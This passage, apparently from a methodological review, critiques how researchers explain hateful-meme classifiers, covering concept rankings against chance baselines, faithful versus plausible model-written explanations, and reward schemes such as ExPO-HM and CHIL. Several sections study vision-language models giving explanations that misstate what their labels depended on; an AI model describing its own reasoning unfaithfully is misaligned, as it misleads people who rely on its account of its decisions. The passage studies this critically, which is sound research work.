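That comparison doesn't hold up. Kiela and colleagues reported accuracy and AUROC, which measure different things from F1. Their official test set also has fixed shares of hateful memes and confounders, and an expert checked every label. A random sample of training memes doesn't have those fixed shares, and it may separate a hateful meme from its confounders, in which case the model has seen the same caption in training with the opposite label.

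F1 depends heavily on the share of offensive memes. If this share is $q$, a program that labels every meme offensive has a precision of $q$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 for the offensive class is $2q/(1+q)$. On a balanced test set this is 66.7%, although only half the labels are correct. One can't tell how good the 70.36% is without knowing the share of offensive memes in the split and whether the score is for the offensive class or an average of both classes.

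A better comparison, which the paper doesn't include, would be with an ordinary VisualBERT trained and tested on the same split. It would show whether the changes to the model reduced its performance.

### Are the top concepts relevant?

To find out whether the model was right for the right reasons, the researchers tagged the offensive test memes with the relevant concepts from the list. They then measured each ranking's recall at 5, which is the share of a meme's relevant concepts that appear in the top five, averaged over all memes. If a meme has four relevant concepts and two of them are in the top five, its recall is 0.5. They treat higher scores as a sign of a more trustworthy model.

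They ranked the concepts by RITE and by six attribution methods, and repeated the test with one part of the model left out at a time:

| Ranking | Full model | No dynamic routing | No gradient reversal | No de-confounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RITE | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Saliency | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
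| GradientSHAP | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Input times gradient | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

RITE has the lowest recall of all seven in the full model. Its recall drops from 0.26 to 0.21 without routing, and the researchers still count this as evidence that routing is essential.

The paper doesn't say what score random guessing would get, but this is easy to work out. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not from the paper.) If someone draws five of the 18 concepts at random, each relevant concept has a chance of 5/18 of being among them. For a meme with $k$ relevant concepts, the expected number found is $5k/18$, and the expected recall is

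$$\frac{5k/18}{k} = \frac{5}{18} \approx 0.28,$$

whatever $k$ is. RITE's 0.26 is slightly below this. If "funny" is never relevant to an offensive meme, a random draw from the other 17 concepts would average 5/17, or 0.29, the same as integrated gradients.

RITE's precision at 5 is 0.18, which is no better than picking concepts at random. At that precision, an average of 0.9 of the five concepts it picks for each meme are relevant. Together with a recall of 0.26, this suggests that a typical meme has about 3.5 relevant concepts, so picking at random from the 18 concepts would give a precision of 3.5/18, or 0.19.

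If the test split contains 250 offensive memes with three or four relevant concepts each, the average recall of random draws would be 0.28 with a standard error of about 0.014. RITE's score would then be well within the range of chance, and DeepSHAP's 0.31 would be a little over two standard errors above the random average. The researchers warn that small differences between graphics processors can change attribution scores considerably, and they ran the attribution methods on a different software version from the main model.

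A ranking can also do much better than chance without depending on the meme. The five most common concepts after "funny" are "indecency", "holocaust", "nazism", "extremism" and "immigration", which account for 2,737 of the 5,712 tags other than "funny". If the test memes have similar tags, listing these five concepts for every meme would find about 48% of the relevant concepts, far more than any method in the table. Listing the five rarest would find about 12%.

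This makes the results of removing each component hard to interpret. Without dynamic routing, every meme gets the same weights, so the same few concepts may rank highest most of the time, and recall depends mainly on how common those concepts are. Adding routing raises RITE's recall from below chance to about chance, which doesn't show that routing finds the right concepts. Similarly, the higher recall without de-confounding may come from common concepts that rank highly whatever the meme.

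A score near chance could mean that RITE correctly identifies what the model depends on, and that the model depends mostly on irrelevant concepts, so many of its correct labels are accidents. It could also mean that the vectors no longer represent the concepts they are named after, in which case the ranking reveals little about the model's reasons. The relevance test can't distinguish between these cases, so it doesn't measure whether the model is trustworthy.

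### Objections and the researchers' replies

In an appendix, Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal answer several objections, including that the method is causal only in how it ranks concepts. They reply that the concepts are causal because the structural causal model treats them as causes and the classifier implements that model.

Setting a concept's weight to zero is indeed a real intervention, and any change in the output is a real effect of the vector that was removed. But this doesn't show that the vector represents the concept it is named after. If the vector called "anti-muslim" has come to represent long captions, its RITE is the effect of representing long captions. Testing whether the name fits would require checking that the vector's weight or effect rises when someone edits a meme to include the concept and falls when they edit it out.

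Another objection is that removing a concept from $L$ doesn't remove it from the caption or the picture, since $t$ and $v$ are the same in both terms of the RITE formula. If a caption contains an obvious racist stereotype, the model can still respond to it after the "racism" vector is removed, and RITE will be low even though the label depends on the racism.

The researchers reply that gradient reversal prevents the caption and picture from being sufficient for classification, and that de-confounding prevents related concepts from filling in for the missing one. But gradient reversal only affects $m$, the vector that VisualBERT produces when there is no concept mixture. When the mixture is present, VisualBERT still receives the whole caption and picture. It could meet the training objective by using $L$ as an on-off switch, as follows:

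| Input to VisualBERT | What the model does | Training objective |
|---|---|---|
| Caption and picture, no mixture | Ignores them and gives no hint of the label | Met |
| Caption and picture, any mixture | Classifies from the caption and picture | Met |

If the mixture doesn't reveal the label, this model satisfies all three objectives, but the label doesn't depend on which concepts the mixture contains, so every RITE would be zero. Nothing suggests that the real model is this extreme, but it could be partly like this, and RITE would then miss decision factors that reach the output through the caption or the picture.

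The last objection is that de-confounding makes the top concepts less relevant, lowering RITE's recall from 0.30 to 0.26. The researchers keep de-confounding anyway. They argue that if the model can recover a concept from the rest of the mixture, the concept is still there, and the change in output doesn't measure the effect of removing it. They add that the higher scores without de-confounding may not reflect true causality.

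Whatever one thinks of the projection, the principle is sound. A measure of what a model depends on shouldn't get credit for agreeing with people, because the model may really depend on something irrelevant. But the same principle applies to the other components, so the paper is inconsistent when it uses higher relevance as an argument for dynamic routing and gradient reversal but doesn't count lower relevance against de-confounding.

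### What this implies for an ordinary VisualBERT

An ordinary VisualBERT has no concept input and therefore no RITE scores. Findings about the modified model would apply to it only if both models reached their labels in similar ways, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Gradient reversal trains the modified model to keep information about the label out of the vector it computes from the caption and picture alone, whereas an ordinary VisualBERT classifies memes from that kind of vector. The modified model is also about three times as large, with 350 million parameters instead of 112 million.

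Some findings might also hold for an ordinary VisualBERT, because both models learn from the same memes. If the name "Mohammed" occurs mostly in hateful training memes, the ordinary model could easily learn the same shortcut. But we can test this without concept vectors, by replacing the name in the caption and running the ordinary model again.

The successor study leaves the classifier as it is. Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, freeze a trained classifier, with an ordinary VisualBERT among those they test, and train a separate program to write a sentence about each of its decisions. The program includes a copy of the classifier's final network, the part that turns VisualBERT's output vector into a label. To make the copy behave like the original, they use interchange interventions:

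1. They run the final network on one meme and record the values of some of its neurons.
2. They run it on a second meme, but with the recorded values in place of the neurons' own.
3. They do the same in the copy, and adjust the program to bring the copy's output probabilities closer to the original's.

Each training step exchanges a random 20% of the neurons. Two networks that work differently can give the same labels, but they are less likely to respond in the same way to the same internal changes.

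This avoids the main problem with the modified model, since the explanations concern an unaltered classifier. But the exchanged neurons aren't matched to named concepts. When the copy responds to an exchange as the original does, this indicates that the two final networks work alike, but not that the original depends on a concept such as racism or the Holocaust. The exchanges also take place after VisualBERT has combined the caption and picture, so they don't test what it used to combine them.

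## Explanations that the model writes itself

The CAuSE study needed a separate program to put VisualBERT's decisions into words, but a vision-language model can write its own explanations. For the skunk meme, it might write that the meme is offensive because it likens a person's smell to a skunk's. That is the right reason for the label, but a reader can't tell from the explanation whether the model chose the label for that reason.

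### Faithful and plausible explanations

Because a faithful explanation has to match the decision and a plausible one only has to convince people, either can occur without the other. Suppose one model labels the skunk meme offensive because of the caption and picture together, while another reacts to the word "smell" over any picture. Each of them could write either of two explanations:

| | "It compares the person to a skunk" | "The caption contains the word 'smell'" |
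|---|---|---|
| Label depends on caption and picture | Faithful and plausible | Incomplete and not plausible |
| Label depends on the word "smell" | Plausible but not faithful | Faithful but not plausible |

A reader who has only the meme, the label and the explanation would accept the left column and reject the right one, whichever model wrote them. A tester has to replace the skunk with roses and run the model again to find out which model it is. If the label stays "offensive", the explanation about the skunk gave a false account of the decision, even if it describes the meme well.

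VLMs can write plausible explanations without having made any decision. Saha and colleagues gave three VLMs memes along with the correct labels, and told them to argue for the given label without expressing doubt. A fourth model merged their explanations. Another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the merged explanations with ones that people had corrected, and scored the merged ones 9.14 out of 10 for referring to the same visual content and 9.34 for coherence. These explanations can't be faithful to the models' decisions, because the labels came from the instructions.

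### Before or after the label

A VLM generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends only on the input and the tokens before it. Let $x$ be the meme with its instructions, $d$ the label and $e$ the explanation. The probability of a complete answer is then

$$\underbrace{P(d \mid x)\,P(e \mid d, x)}_{\text{label first}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{P(e \mid x)\,P(d \mid e, x)}_{\text{explanation first}}.$$

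If the model writes the label first, the label's probability doesn't depend on $e$, so the explanation can't have produced it. Chowdhury and colleagues asked for the label first. So did Zhou, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), who tested in *I Came, I Saw, I Explained* whether eight VLMs could detect and explain figurative meaning in memes, such as sarcasm or metaphor. An explanation written afterwards can still be faithful, for instance if the same internal information about the skunk led to both the label and the explanation. But it can also simply justify whatever label precedes it.

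If the model writes its explanation before the label, the label may depend on the explanation, or the model may compute the same label from the meme regardless of what it wrote. One could check by keeping the meme, replacing the explanation with a different one, and seeing whether the label changes.

Even when the label depends on the explanation, the explanation may come from a shortcut. One caption in the Hateful Memes data advertises a truck that comes with a dishwasher. The caption is a harmless joke about an appliance over one picture, but it equates a woman with a dishwasher over another. Whenever a caption contains "dishwasher", a model might write that the meme demeans women and then derive its label from that sentence. It would label the hateful version correctly by accident, since it would write the same sentence about the harmless one.

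What a model writes before judging a meme can affect its judgment. Saha and colleagues tested VLMs on MuPHI, their collection of 1,630 memes with generated pictures, in which the harm comes only from the combination of picture and text. Telling six open models to describe the picture and the text separately before judging raised macro-F1 by an average of 17.5 points compared with asking for a judgment directly. On the Hateful Memes data, the same instruction helped three of the six models and hurt the other three.

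It also lowered the score of GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the test, from 81.1 to 77.7 on MuPHI. In one of the new errors, GPT-5.5 recognized the same sexual innuendo under both instructions. It called the meme harmful under one and benign under the other, where it applied a narrower standard of harm. An explanation that mentions only the innuendo would therefore leave out the standard of harm, which also affected the label.

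### The self-consistency check

*Seeing Through VisualBERT* uses a check that Madsen, Chandar and Reddy had described for language models. It tests whether a model can predict how it would label an altered meme:

1. The model labels a meme as offensive or not offensive.
2. It rewrites the text of the meme so that the label should flip.
3. The researchers put the new text into the picture in place of the old one.
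4. The model labels the new meme in a fresh session, where its earlier answers can't influence it.
5. If the label has flipped, the model passes.

GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, received the meme's text and a written description of the picture. It had to explain its label before rewriting the text.

The paper shows two memes on which GPT-3.5 failed this check and two on which LLaVA-1.6-34B, an open VLM, did. Each time, the model rewrote the text to reverse its label, then gave the new version the same label as before. The paper concludes that people shouldn't trust such explanations to reveal a model's inner workings. The four examples show that both models can fail the check, but not how often they do, because the paper doesn't report how many memes the researchers tried.

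It is also unclear what a failure implies about the explanation, because the check does not use it. When the model rewrites the text, it in effect predicts that it would label the new version differently, and a failure shows that this prediction was wrong. Suppose GPT-3.5 correctly reports that a racist stereotype led to its label, then writes a new caption that drops the stereotype but contains another insult. The label should stay "offensive", so the model would fail the check because it rewrote the caption badly. If the picture is offensive on its own, no new text can make the meme harmless.

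A model can also pass the check with an unfaithful explanation. A model that ignores pictures might explain its label on the skunk meme by mentioning the skunk, and then change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". The label flips as predicted, although the skunk in the picture did not affect it. A better test would change whatever the explanation mentions, here by replacing the skunk. It would also change something the explanation leaves out, such as the color of the lettering, to check that the label stays the same.

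### How often labels fail to change

Saha and colleagues tested models on pairs of memes with opposite correct labels. They used 457 pairs from MuPHI with the same picture but different texts, and 1,050 pairs from the Hateful Memes data with the same text but different pictures. The flip rate is the share of pairs for which a model gives two different labels, and the correct flip rate is the share for which both labels are right.

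Without special training, the flip rate was below 50% for almost every combination of model and instructions. The correct flip rate never exceeded 35% on MuPHI or 25% on the Hateful Memes pairs. If a model's explanation is that the picture and text are harmful together, but its label stays the same after one of them changes, the explanation probably doesn't describe what the label depended on. However, the change might have lowered the label's probability without crossing the threshold. The flip rates don't show how often a model gave such an explanation and kept its label, because the study reports them separately from its ratings of the explanations.

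Explanations sometimes contradict the labels they accompany. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the explanations of six open models supported the models' own labels on 96 MuPHI memes. Between 70.8% and 95.8% did, depending on the model and the instructions. If the judge was right, up to 29% of the explanations didn't support the label, so they can't fully account for the decision. The true rate of unfaithful explanations may be much higher, because an explanation can support a label without describing how the model chose it. For example, the model that reacts to the word "smell" would easily pass this test, because a comparison with a skunk supports the label "offensive".

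### Why rewarding the label reinforces any reason

Developers can train a VLM to write an explanation before its label, and reward it when the label is right. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same meme, and a program assigns each answer $g$ a reward $r_g$ and converts it into an advantage,

$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

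Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The update applies to every token in the answer, including those in the explanation.

Suppose a model writes four answers about the skunk meme, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one:

| Explanation | Label | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The caption compares the person to the skunk | Offensive | 1 | +1 |
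| Skunks are ugly | Offensive | 1 | +1 |
| The caption compares the person to the skunk | Not offensive | −1 | −1 |
| The caption is a kind compliment | Not offensive | −1 | −1 |

The first two answers get the same reinforcement, although only one gives the right reason. Training discourages the third and fourth answers equally, although the third answer's explanation identifies the insult. Saha and colleagues point out that any explanation that ends in the right label earns this kind of reward.

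Rewarding correct labels can still improve reasons indirectly. If right reasons lead to correct labels more often than wrong reasons do, they will receive more reward over many memes. Benign confounders should help with this, because a reason that ignores the picture will produce errors on them. But when a shortcut gives the correct label just as often, the right reason receives no more reward than the shortcut.

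### ExPO-HM: rewarding confident labels

ExPO-HM, the explain-first system by Mei and colleagues, follows the way human moderators learn, starting with written rules and detailed categories:

1. Qwen2.5-VL receives memes together with a policy manual that defines the categories, and learns to name details such as the target group and type of attack.
2. In the first half of GRPO training, it writes an explanation followed by these detailed labels.
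3. In the second half, half of the examples ask for the detailed labels and half ask only whether the meme is hateful.

The reward has three parts. The model gets 1 point for using the required format and up to 1 point for a correct label, with partial credit for detailed labels. The third part depends on how certain the model is of its label after writing the explanation, measured by the entropy

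$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_d P(d \mid e, x)\,\ln P(d \mid e, x).$$

With two possible labels, the entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each a probability of 50%, 0.33 when it gives one of them 90%, and 0.06 when it gives one 99%. A correct label with an entropy of at most 0.1 earns an extra 0.2 points, and this bonus shrinks as the entropy rises. A wrong label loses 0.05 points if the model was that certain, but earns up to 0.2 if it was uncertain.

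The detailed labels make some accidentally correct answers less likely. A model that has to name women as the target and dehumanization as the attack can't earn full credit just by answering "hateful". But it could learn shortcuts for these labels too, and nothing in the reward checks the text of the explanation.

Mei and colleagues use the entropy as a stand-in for the quality of the reasoning, on the principle that good reasoning should lead to a sharp and correct decision. But the decision can be just as sharp if the reasoning played no part in it. For example, a model might assign "hateful" a probability of 99% as soon as it receives the meme, and keep it there whatever it writes next. Its entropy would be 0.06, so it would get the full bonus whenever it was right. Testing whether the explanation made a difference would require comparing the label probabilities with and without it, or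 with a different explanation in its place.

Mei and colleagues support their measure with a correlation of −0.78 between the entropy and the grades a language model gave the explanations. Each of the 60 data points is the average result of one training run, so the correlation shows that systems with lower entropy tend to get better grades. It doesn't show that low entropy identifies the better explanations from a single model, because better training could improve both entropy and grades.

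The seven-billion-parameter version of ExPO-HM reached a macro-F1 of 81.1 on the Hateful Memes data, compared with 75.0 for training on labels alone and 74.5 for ordinary GRPO. A language model graded how closely the explanations matched the human-written reasons in HatReD, and gave ExPO-HM 6.2 out of 10, ordinary GRPO 5.2 and the untrained model 5.0. Human raters gave ExPO-HM's explanations an average helpfulness score of 2.2 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for ordinary GRPO. They judged that the explanation supported the label in 100% of ExPO-HM's answers and 96% of those from ordinary GRPO.

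Mei and colleagues also tried starting with imitation of the human-written reasons instead of the policy manual. After the same GRPO training, this model had a lower macro-F1 (79.2) and a lower grade for how closely its explanations resembled the human reasons (5.7).

### ProKDA: learning explanations separately

Xu and colleagues train ProKDA in separate stages because they think learning to explain and learning to classify interfere with each other. In the first stage, Qwen2.5-VL learns to reproduce each training meme's label together with GPT-4o's account of what the text and the picture each convey and how they work together. In the second stage, it learns to produce only the label. The third stage uses memes for which the model's confidence was low (below 60% for the larger model) and applies direct preference optimization, which makes the correct label more likely relative to the wrong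 one.

The last two stages include no reward for explanations. The larger model scored a macro-F1 of 83.4 on the Hateful Memes data, about two points above ExPO-HM, which uses the same base model.

The model writes its explanations separately from the yes-or-no answers that count toward this score, so the explanations can't have produced those answers. It learned to explain from texts that GPT-4o wrote after being given the correct label. These texts may contain accurate information about a meme, but they argue for a label that was already known and don't describe how the trained model reaches its answer.

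Two language models and three master's students graded the explanations from 1 to 5 against the reasons in HatReD. Soundness measures whether an explanation is logical and fits the meme and the human reason. The students' average score for soundness rose from 2.14 for the untrained model to 3.51 after the first stage and 3.67 at the end. Their average for persuasiveness rose from 2.39 to 3.82 and then to 4.06. Xu and colleagues interpret the gains between the first stage and the end as a sign that the later training aligned the model's background knowledge with its decisions.

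There may be a simpler explanation. HatReD covers only hateful memes, so a model that considers one harmless is very unlikely to match the reference explanation. If later training helps the model recognize more of these memes as hateful, its grades should rise even if it gets no better at explaining them. This could also have raised ExPO-HM's grade when its explanations were compared with HatReD's. Grading only the explanations of memes that every version labeled correctly would remove this effect.

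### CHIL: rewarding the text of the explanation

Saha and colleagues add a reward for the explanation itself. In their method, CHIL, a smaller language model reads the meme's text, the explanation and the label. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of three things: whether the explanation connects something in the picture with something in the text, whether its steps follow from the evidence it mentions, and whether the label follows from the reasoning. The average, divided by 3, is a score $R_{\text{res}}$ between 0 and 1. The total reward is

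$$R = R_{\text{out}} + 0.4\,c\,R_{\text{res}},$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, and $c$ is 1 for a correct label and 0.25 for a wrong one.

In the skunk example, suppose the four explanations score 1, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.44 in order. The rewards become 1.40, 1.13, −0.93 and −0.96, and the advantages +1.12, +0.88, −0.99 and −1.01. The right reason now gets more reinforcement than the remark about ugly skunks, though the remark still gets a lot. Explanations matter much more when all the answers have the correct label, because the advantages under CHIL then depend entirely on the differences between the explanations. A label-only reward would be the same for every answer, so the model would learn nothing from it.

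The smaller model doesn't receive the picture, so it can't check the explanation against it. An explanation that reasons consistently from an invented detail could get the full score. The score also doesn't measure whether the label depended on the explanation. As with the entropy in ExPO-HM, a model could base its label on a shortcut and still earn the reward if its explanation is well argued.

The flip rates provide some evidence about the labels. For Qwen2.5-VL, the correct flip rate on MuPHI was 21.3% after training on labels alone and 25.1% after CHIL. On the Hateful Memes pairs, the correct flip rate rose from 16.3% to 20.6%, while the overall flip rate rose from 18.5% to 30.9%. In most of the additional flips, therefore, the model labeled the harmless meme harmful and the harmful one benign. For InternVL3, another open VLM, both correct flip rates rose by at most half a percentage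 point.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rewarding explanations, since CHIL also adds GRPO training with a reward for correct labels. Saha and colleagues also compared CHIL's explanations with those from GRPO with a label-only reward, and a separate language model rated CHIL's higher, especially for connecting picture and text and for identifying what makes the meme harmful. The researchers attribute much of the improvement in classification to the label reward, and the better explanations to the explanation reward.

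### What the graders compare

The graders in these studies compared explanations with human reasons, with the meme or with the label:

| Study | Graders | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | Language model | Human-written reasons | 6.2 out of 10 for ExPO-HM |
| Mei and colleagues | Three people per meme | Meme and label | Helpfulness of 2.2 out of 4 |
| Xu and colleagues | Three students | Human-written reasons | Soundness of 3.67 out of 5 for ProKDA |
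| Saha and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | Human-corrected explanations | Open models largely matched the reason for the harm in 52% to 76% of cases |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two people | Meme and label | Correctness below 2 out of 4 for three of eight models |

None of these comparisons tests what the label depended on. The model that reacts to the word "smell" could get the top score in every row if it wrote a good explanation of the skunk comparison.

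Zhou and colleagues use "faithfulness" in a different sense, calling an explanation faithful if the picture or text supports everything in it. They rated explanations for 90 memes on this and six other criteria, and the two raters agreed well (a kappa of 0.79). The models did best at covering the important parts of the text, and most did worst on correctness, which measures whether the explanation conveys what the person who posted the meme meant.

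An explanation can be unfaithful in this sense but faithful to the decision. In one meme, a finger lifts a cat's nose so that its mouth opens. The VLM Aya-32B described the finger as a gesture telling the cat to be quiet, and concluded that the meme treats the cat like a human. The picture shows no such gesture. But if the model did misinterpret the finger this way and based its label on that, the explanation accurately describes the model's mistake.

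Another meme shows water spilling before it reaches a glass, as a metaphor for failing to absorb information. All eight models correctly labeled it metaphorical but misinterpreted it, for example as a picture of how people take in information. The correct labels weren't necessarily accidents, because they may have depended on the water and the glass, which are part of the metaphor.

How often the models found figurative meaning is better evidence that they can be right by accident. Zhou and colleagues had the largest model from each of the three families look for six types of figurative meaning in 495 memes where annotators had found none. All three models found at least one type in nearly every meme. If a model gives such labels almost regardless of the meme, many of its correct labels probably don't depend on the details it mentions in its explanations. One could test this by removing those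 details and asking for the label again.

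## What the study of individual memes can show

Pairs of memes with opposite labels can show how often a model ignores a change that matters, but not what it relied on instead. To find that out, researchers usually look at memes one at a time. For a correct label, the procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a meme that the model labeled correctly.
2. List the decision factors for that meme.
3. Have someone who hasn't seen this list write down the offending factors.
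4. Compare the two lists.

For the skunk meme, a person would write down the skunk together with the compliment, while the list for a text-only classifier would contain only the compliment.

Step 2 is the hard one, and published case studies tend to use a ranking of concepts or the model's own justification instead of an actual list of decision factors. When the lists disagree, the model may have reached the label by accident, or the ranking or justification may have been wrong about how the model reached it.

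### Two antisemitic memes

*Seeing Through VisualBERT* reports that its model is not always right for the right reason, and discusses two antisemitic memes that the model correctly labeled offensive. RITE measures the change in probability from removing one of 18 concepts from the model's representation. For each meme, the paper compares the five concepts with the highest RITE to a reference set of relevant concepts.

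For one meme that alludes to the Holocaust, the top five concepts are "violence", "holocaust", "nazism", "anti-muslim" and "terrorism". The paper's appendix lists the reference concepts as "holocaust", "nazism", "genocide" and "extremism". Two concepts match, and the researchers conclude that the model was right for the right reason. But in the main text "violence" is also a reference concept, which would make three matches.

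Even three matches wouldn't establish the conclusion. "Anti-muslim" and "terrorism" are also in the top five, although they seem to have nothing to do with the meme. A label that depends on them would be a mixed case at best. The matching concepts may also have had only a tiny effect, since every meme has a top five, however small the effects are. One could test this by removing "holocaust" and "nazism" together and seeing whether the label changes.

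For the other meme, none of the top five concepts is in the reference set. The researchers call them highly offensive but irrelevant to antisemitism. GradientSHAP, one of the attribution methods they compare with RITE, picked out three fitting concepts ("racism", "holocaust" and "genocide"). The researchers still conclude that the model may have based its correct label on other concepts.

That may be true, but RITE can miss concepts that substitute for each other, as "holocaust" and "genocide" might here, while GradientSHAP could still score both highly. Removing all three fitting concepts at once would test for this. If the label then changed, the meme would be a poor example of a classifier being right by accident.

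### How often random lists match

It helps to know how the comparison would turn out if the model's list had nothing to do with the meme. (The calculations in this subsection are not from the paper.) Suppose a meme has four reference concepts and someone draws five of the 18 concepts at random. The probability of exactly $m$ matches is

$$P(m) = \frac{\binom{4}{m}\binom{14}{5-m}}{\binom{18}{5}}.$$

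The denominator is the number of possible lists of five, 8,568. The numerator is the number of ways to choose $m$ of the four reference concepts and fill the remaining places from the other 14.

| Matches | Lists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,002 | 23.4% |
| 1 | 4,004 | 46.7% |
| 2 | 2,184 | 25.5% |
| 3 | 364 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 14 | 0.2% |

A random list therefore has at least two matches about 30% of the time and none about 23% of the time. Among 150 correctly labeled memes with four reference concepts each, random lists would make about 45 look right for the right reason and about 35 look right by accident, so it would be easy to find an example of each.

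The disagreement over "violence" affects the result. If "violence" belongs in the reference set, three of the set's five concepts match, which happens by chance only about 10% of the time. That would still be weak evidence from one meme, but stronger than two matches out of four.

GradientSHAP's three matches look more impressive, since a random list has three or more only 4.4% of the time with four reference concepts. But the researchers compared six attribution methods. If the six produced independent random lists, at least one would have three or more matches about 24% of the time. (The methods are related, so the true figure is probably lower.)

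A random list most often produces a single match. The paper doesn't say what one match would mean or whether two are always enough.

### Six errors and the reasons offered

The researchers also discuss six memes that the model mislabeled. It called three harmless memes offensive and missed three offensive ones.

| Meme | Error | Top five concepts | Reason offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions "Mohammed" | False alarm | anti-muslim, terrorism, genocide, violence, adult | Dataset bias |
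| Involves "blackness" | False alarm | violence, racism, genocide, anti-muslim, holocaust | Dataset bias |
| Contains the word "jew" | False alarm | violence, genocide, terrorism, extremism, nazism | Inadequate context |
| Wordplay on SpongeBob | Miss | indecency, holocaust, funny, immigration, racism | Missing background knowledge |
| Funny picture unrelated to the text | Miss | holocaust, violence, gore, nazism, funny | Conflict between picture and text |
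| Sexual remark with a violent picture | Miss | misogynistic, gore, holocaust, extremism, nazism | Bias and conflict between picture and text |

The six memes are very different, yet "violence" and "holocaust" each appear in four of their six lists, and "genocide" and "nazism" in three. Chance would produce nearly as much repetition. If the lists were random, we would expect about one of the 18 concepts to appear four or more times, and here two do.

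"Holocaust" is in the top five for all three misses, even though a reference to the Holocaust is hardly a reason to call a meme harmless. RITE ignores the direction of the effect, so the concept may have raised the probability of "offensive", but not enough. Or the vector called "holocaust" may no longer represent the Holocaust. The researchers point out that "funny" appears for two of the misses, which fits their explanation that the model took the SpongeBob meme for a joke. It doesn't appear for the third miss, the sexual remark.

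The categories of reasons also overlap. The researchers attribute the "Mohammed" error to bias and the "jew" error to inadequate context, but they suggest much the same cause for both, a word that the model associates with offensive memes.

They cite the large shares of racist and religious memes in the data as evidence of dataset bias. But a bias toward a word depends on what share of the memes containing it are hateful. If "Mohammed" occurred in 40 hateful training memes and 40 harmless ones, the name alone would be a poor shortcut, however many of the hateful memes were about religion.

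Each of the proposed reasons predicts what would happen if someone changed the meme:

| Proposed reason | Change to make | Expected effect on the probability of "offensive" |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Mohammed" caused the false alarm | Use a different name | Falls |
| A funny picture hid the insult | Use a neutral picture | Rises |
| The model didn't know the wordplay | Spell out its meaning in the caption | Rises |

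The paper reports no such tests, and it calls its explanations "possible" reasons. The last test would need a control, because new words in the spelled-out caption might raise the probability by themselves.

*Prompting for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification* (Cao, Lee and colleagues, 2023) discusses three similar errors made by PromptHate, a system that first turns the picture into a written description. A language model then uses the description and caption to complete the sentence "It was …" with "good" or "bad". In one error, the picture shows a woman pretending to eat or bite a dog, in mockery of Asians, but PromptHate described it only as a woman with her pet dog and classified the meme as harmless.

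This case is unusually informative because the language model never received the picture. Anyone can read its input and confirm that the action is missing, so the action couldn't have affected the output. VisualBERT receives the whole picture, and nobody can tell by looking at the meme which parts affected its output.

In another error, PromptHate classified a harmless meme as hateful. The meme contained a rainbow flag, and Cao and colleagues suggest that the flag may often appear in memes that attack LGBT people. They would have to remove the flag from the description and run the system again to confirm that it caused the error. In a third error, PromptHate missed a joke that likened Jesus on the cross to a scarecrow, which the researchers attribute to a lack of advanced reasoning. The automatic tags identified Jesus, so at least that information was available.

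Cao and colleagues also found a meme with a racial slur that the benchmark labels not hateful, a label they consider questionable. A version of PromptHate that also predicts the target classified the meme as hateful, with race as the target. The score counts this as an error, but the model may well have been right. Anyone who studies individual memes should therefore check the benchmark's label before asking why the model's prediction matches or differs from it.

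A classifier's errors can help find labels that are right by accident. If the name "Mohammed" is enough to make VisualBERT call a harmless meme offensive, it may also be enough when the meme is hateful and the label is therefore correct. A tester could collect hateful memes with that name that VisualBERT labels correctly, remove the attack from each but keep the name, and count how many it still calls offensive.

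### Correct labels with poor justifications

Chowdhury and colleagues looked at written justifications instead of concept rankings. They ran their four VLMs on the same 500 memes twice, once with instructions alone and once with three labeled examples added. The F1 scores for hateful memes ranged from 0.44 to 0.62:

| Model | Instructions only | With three examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 0.45 | 0.47 |
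| Qwen2-7B | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Two correct labels came with bad justifications. GPT-4o mini labeled a racist meme about Black children hateful. The caption uses a familiar joke format to compare the children to a shooting range, but the model's justification called the format itself derogatory and didn't mention the shooting range. LLaVA labeled a misogynistic meme hateful, but its justification relied on a phrase that isn't in the meme, about the most dangerous people on the planet.

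Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the models used flawed shortcuts instead of combining picture and text. The justifications are certainly wrong about the memes, but it is less clear whether the labels were right by accident, because the instructions ask for the label before the justification. GPT-4o mini could have labeled the meme hateful because of the shooting range and then written a poor justification.

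Two edits would help decide. One replaces "shooting range" with something harmless, such as "playground", and the other keeps the shooting range but drops the joke format from the caption.

| Label without the shooting range | Label without the joke format | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Not hateful | Hateful | The label depended on the offence, and the justification was unfaithful |
| Hateful | Not hateful | The label was an accident, and the justification was roughly faithful |
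| Hateful | Hateful | The label probably depended on something else, such as the children in the picture |
| Not hateful | Not hateful | The label depended on both |

The study doesn't report how often correct labels came with flawed justifications. The published recall figures imply roughly 800 correct "hateful" labels over the eight runs, and the paper describes two of them. The discussion says that models often reached the right answer through flawed logic, but the paper gives no count to support "often". The method section describes a manual review of the misclassified memes, which would not include any correct labels. The paper also mentions patterns in correct classifications, so the researchers evidently looked at some, but it doesn't say how many or how they chose them.

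Another of their cases is closer to an experiment, because LLaVA labeled the same meme, which includes a photograph of Nazi soldiers, under both sets of instructions. The researchers write that adding examples changed the label from "non-hateful" to "hateful", but the printed answers show the reverse. Their explanation, that the examples led LLaVA not to use its historical knowledge, fits the printed answers.

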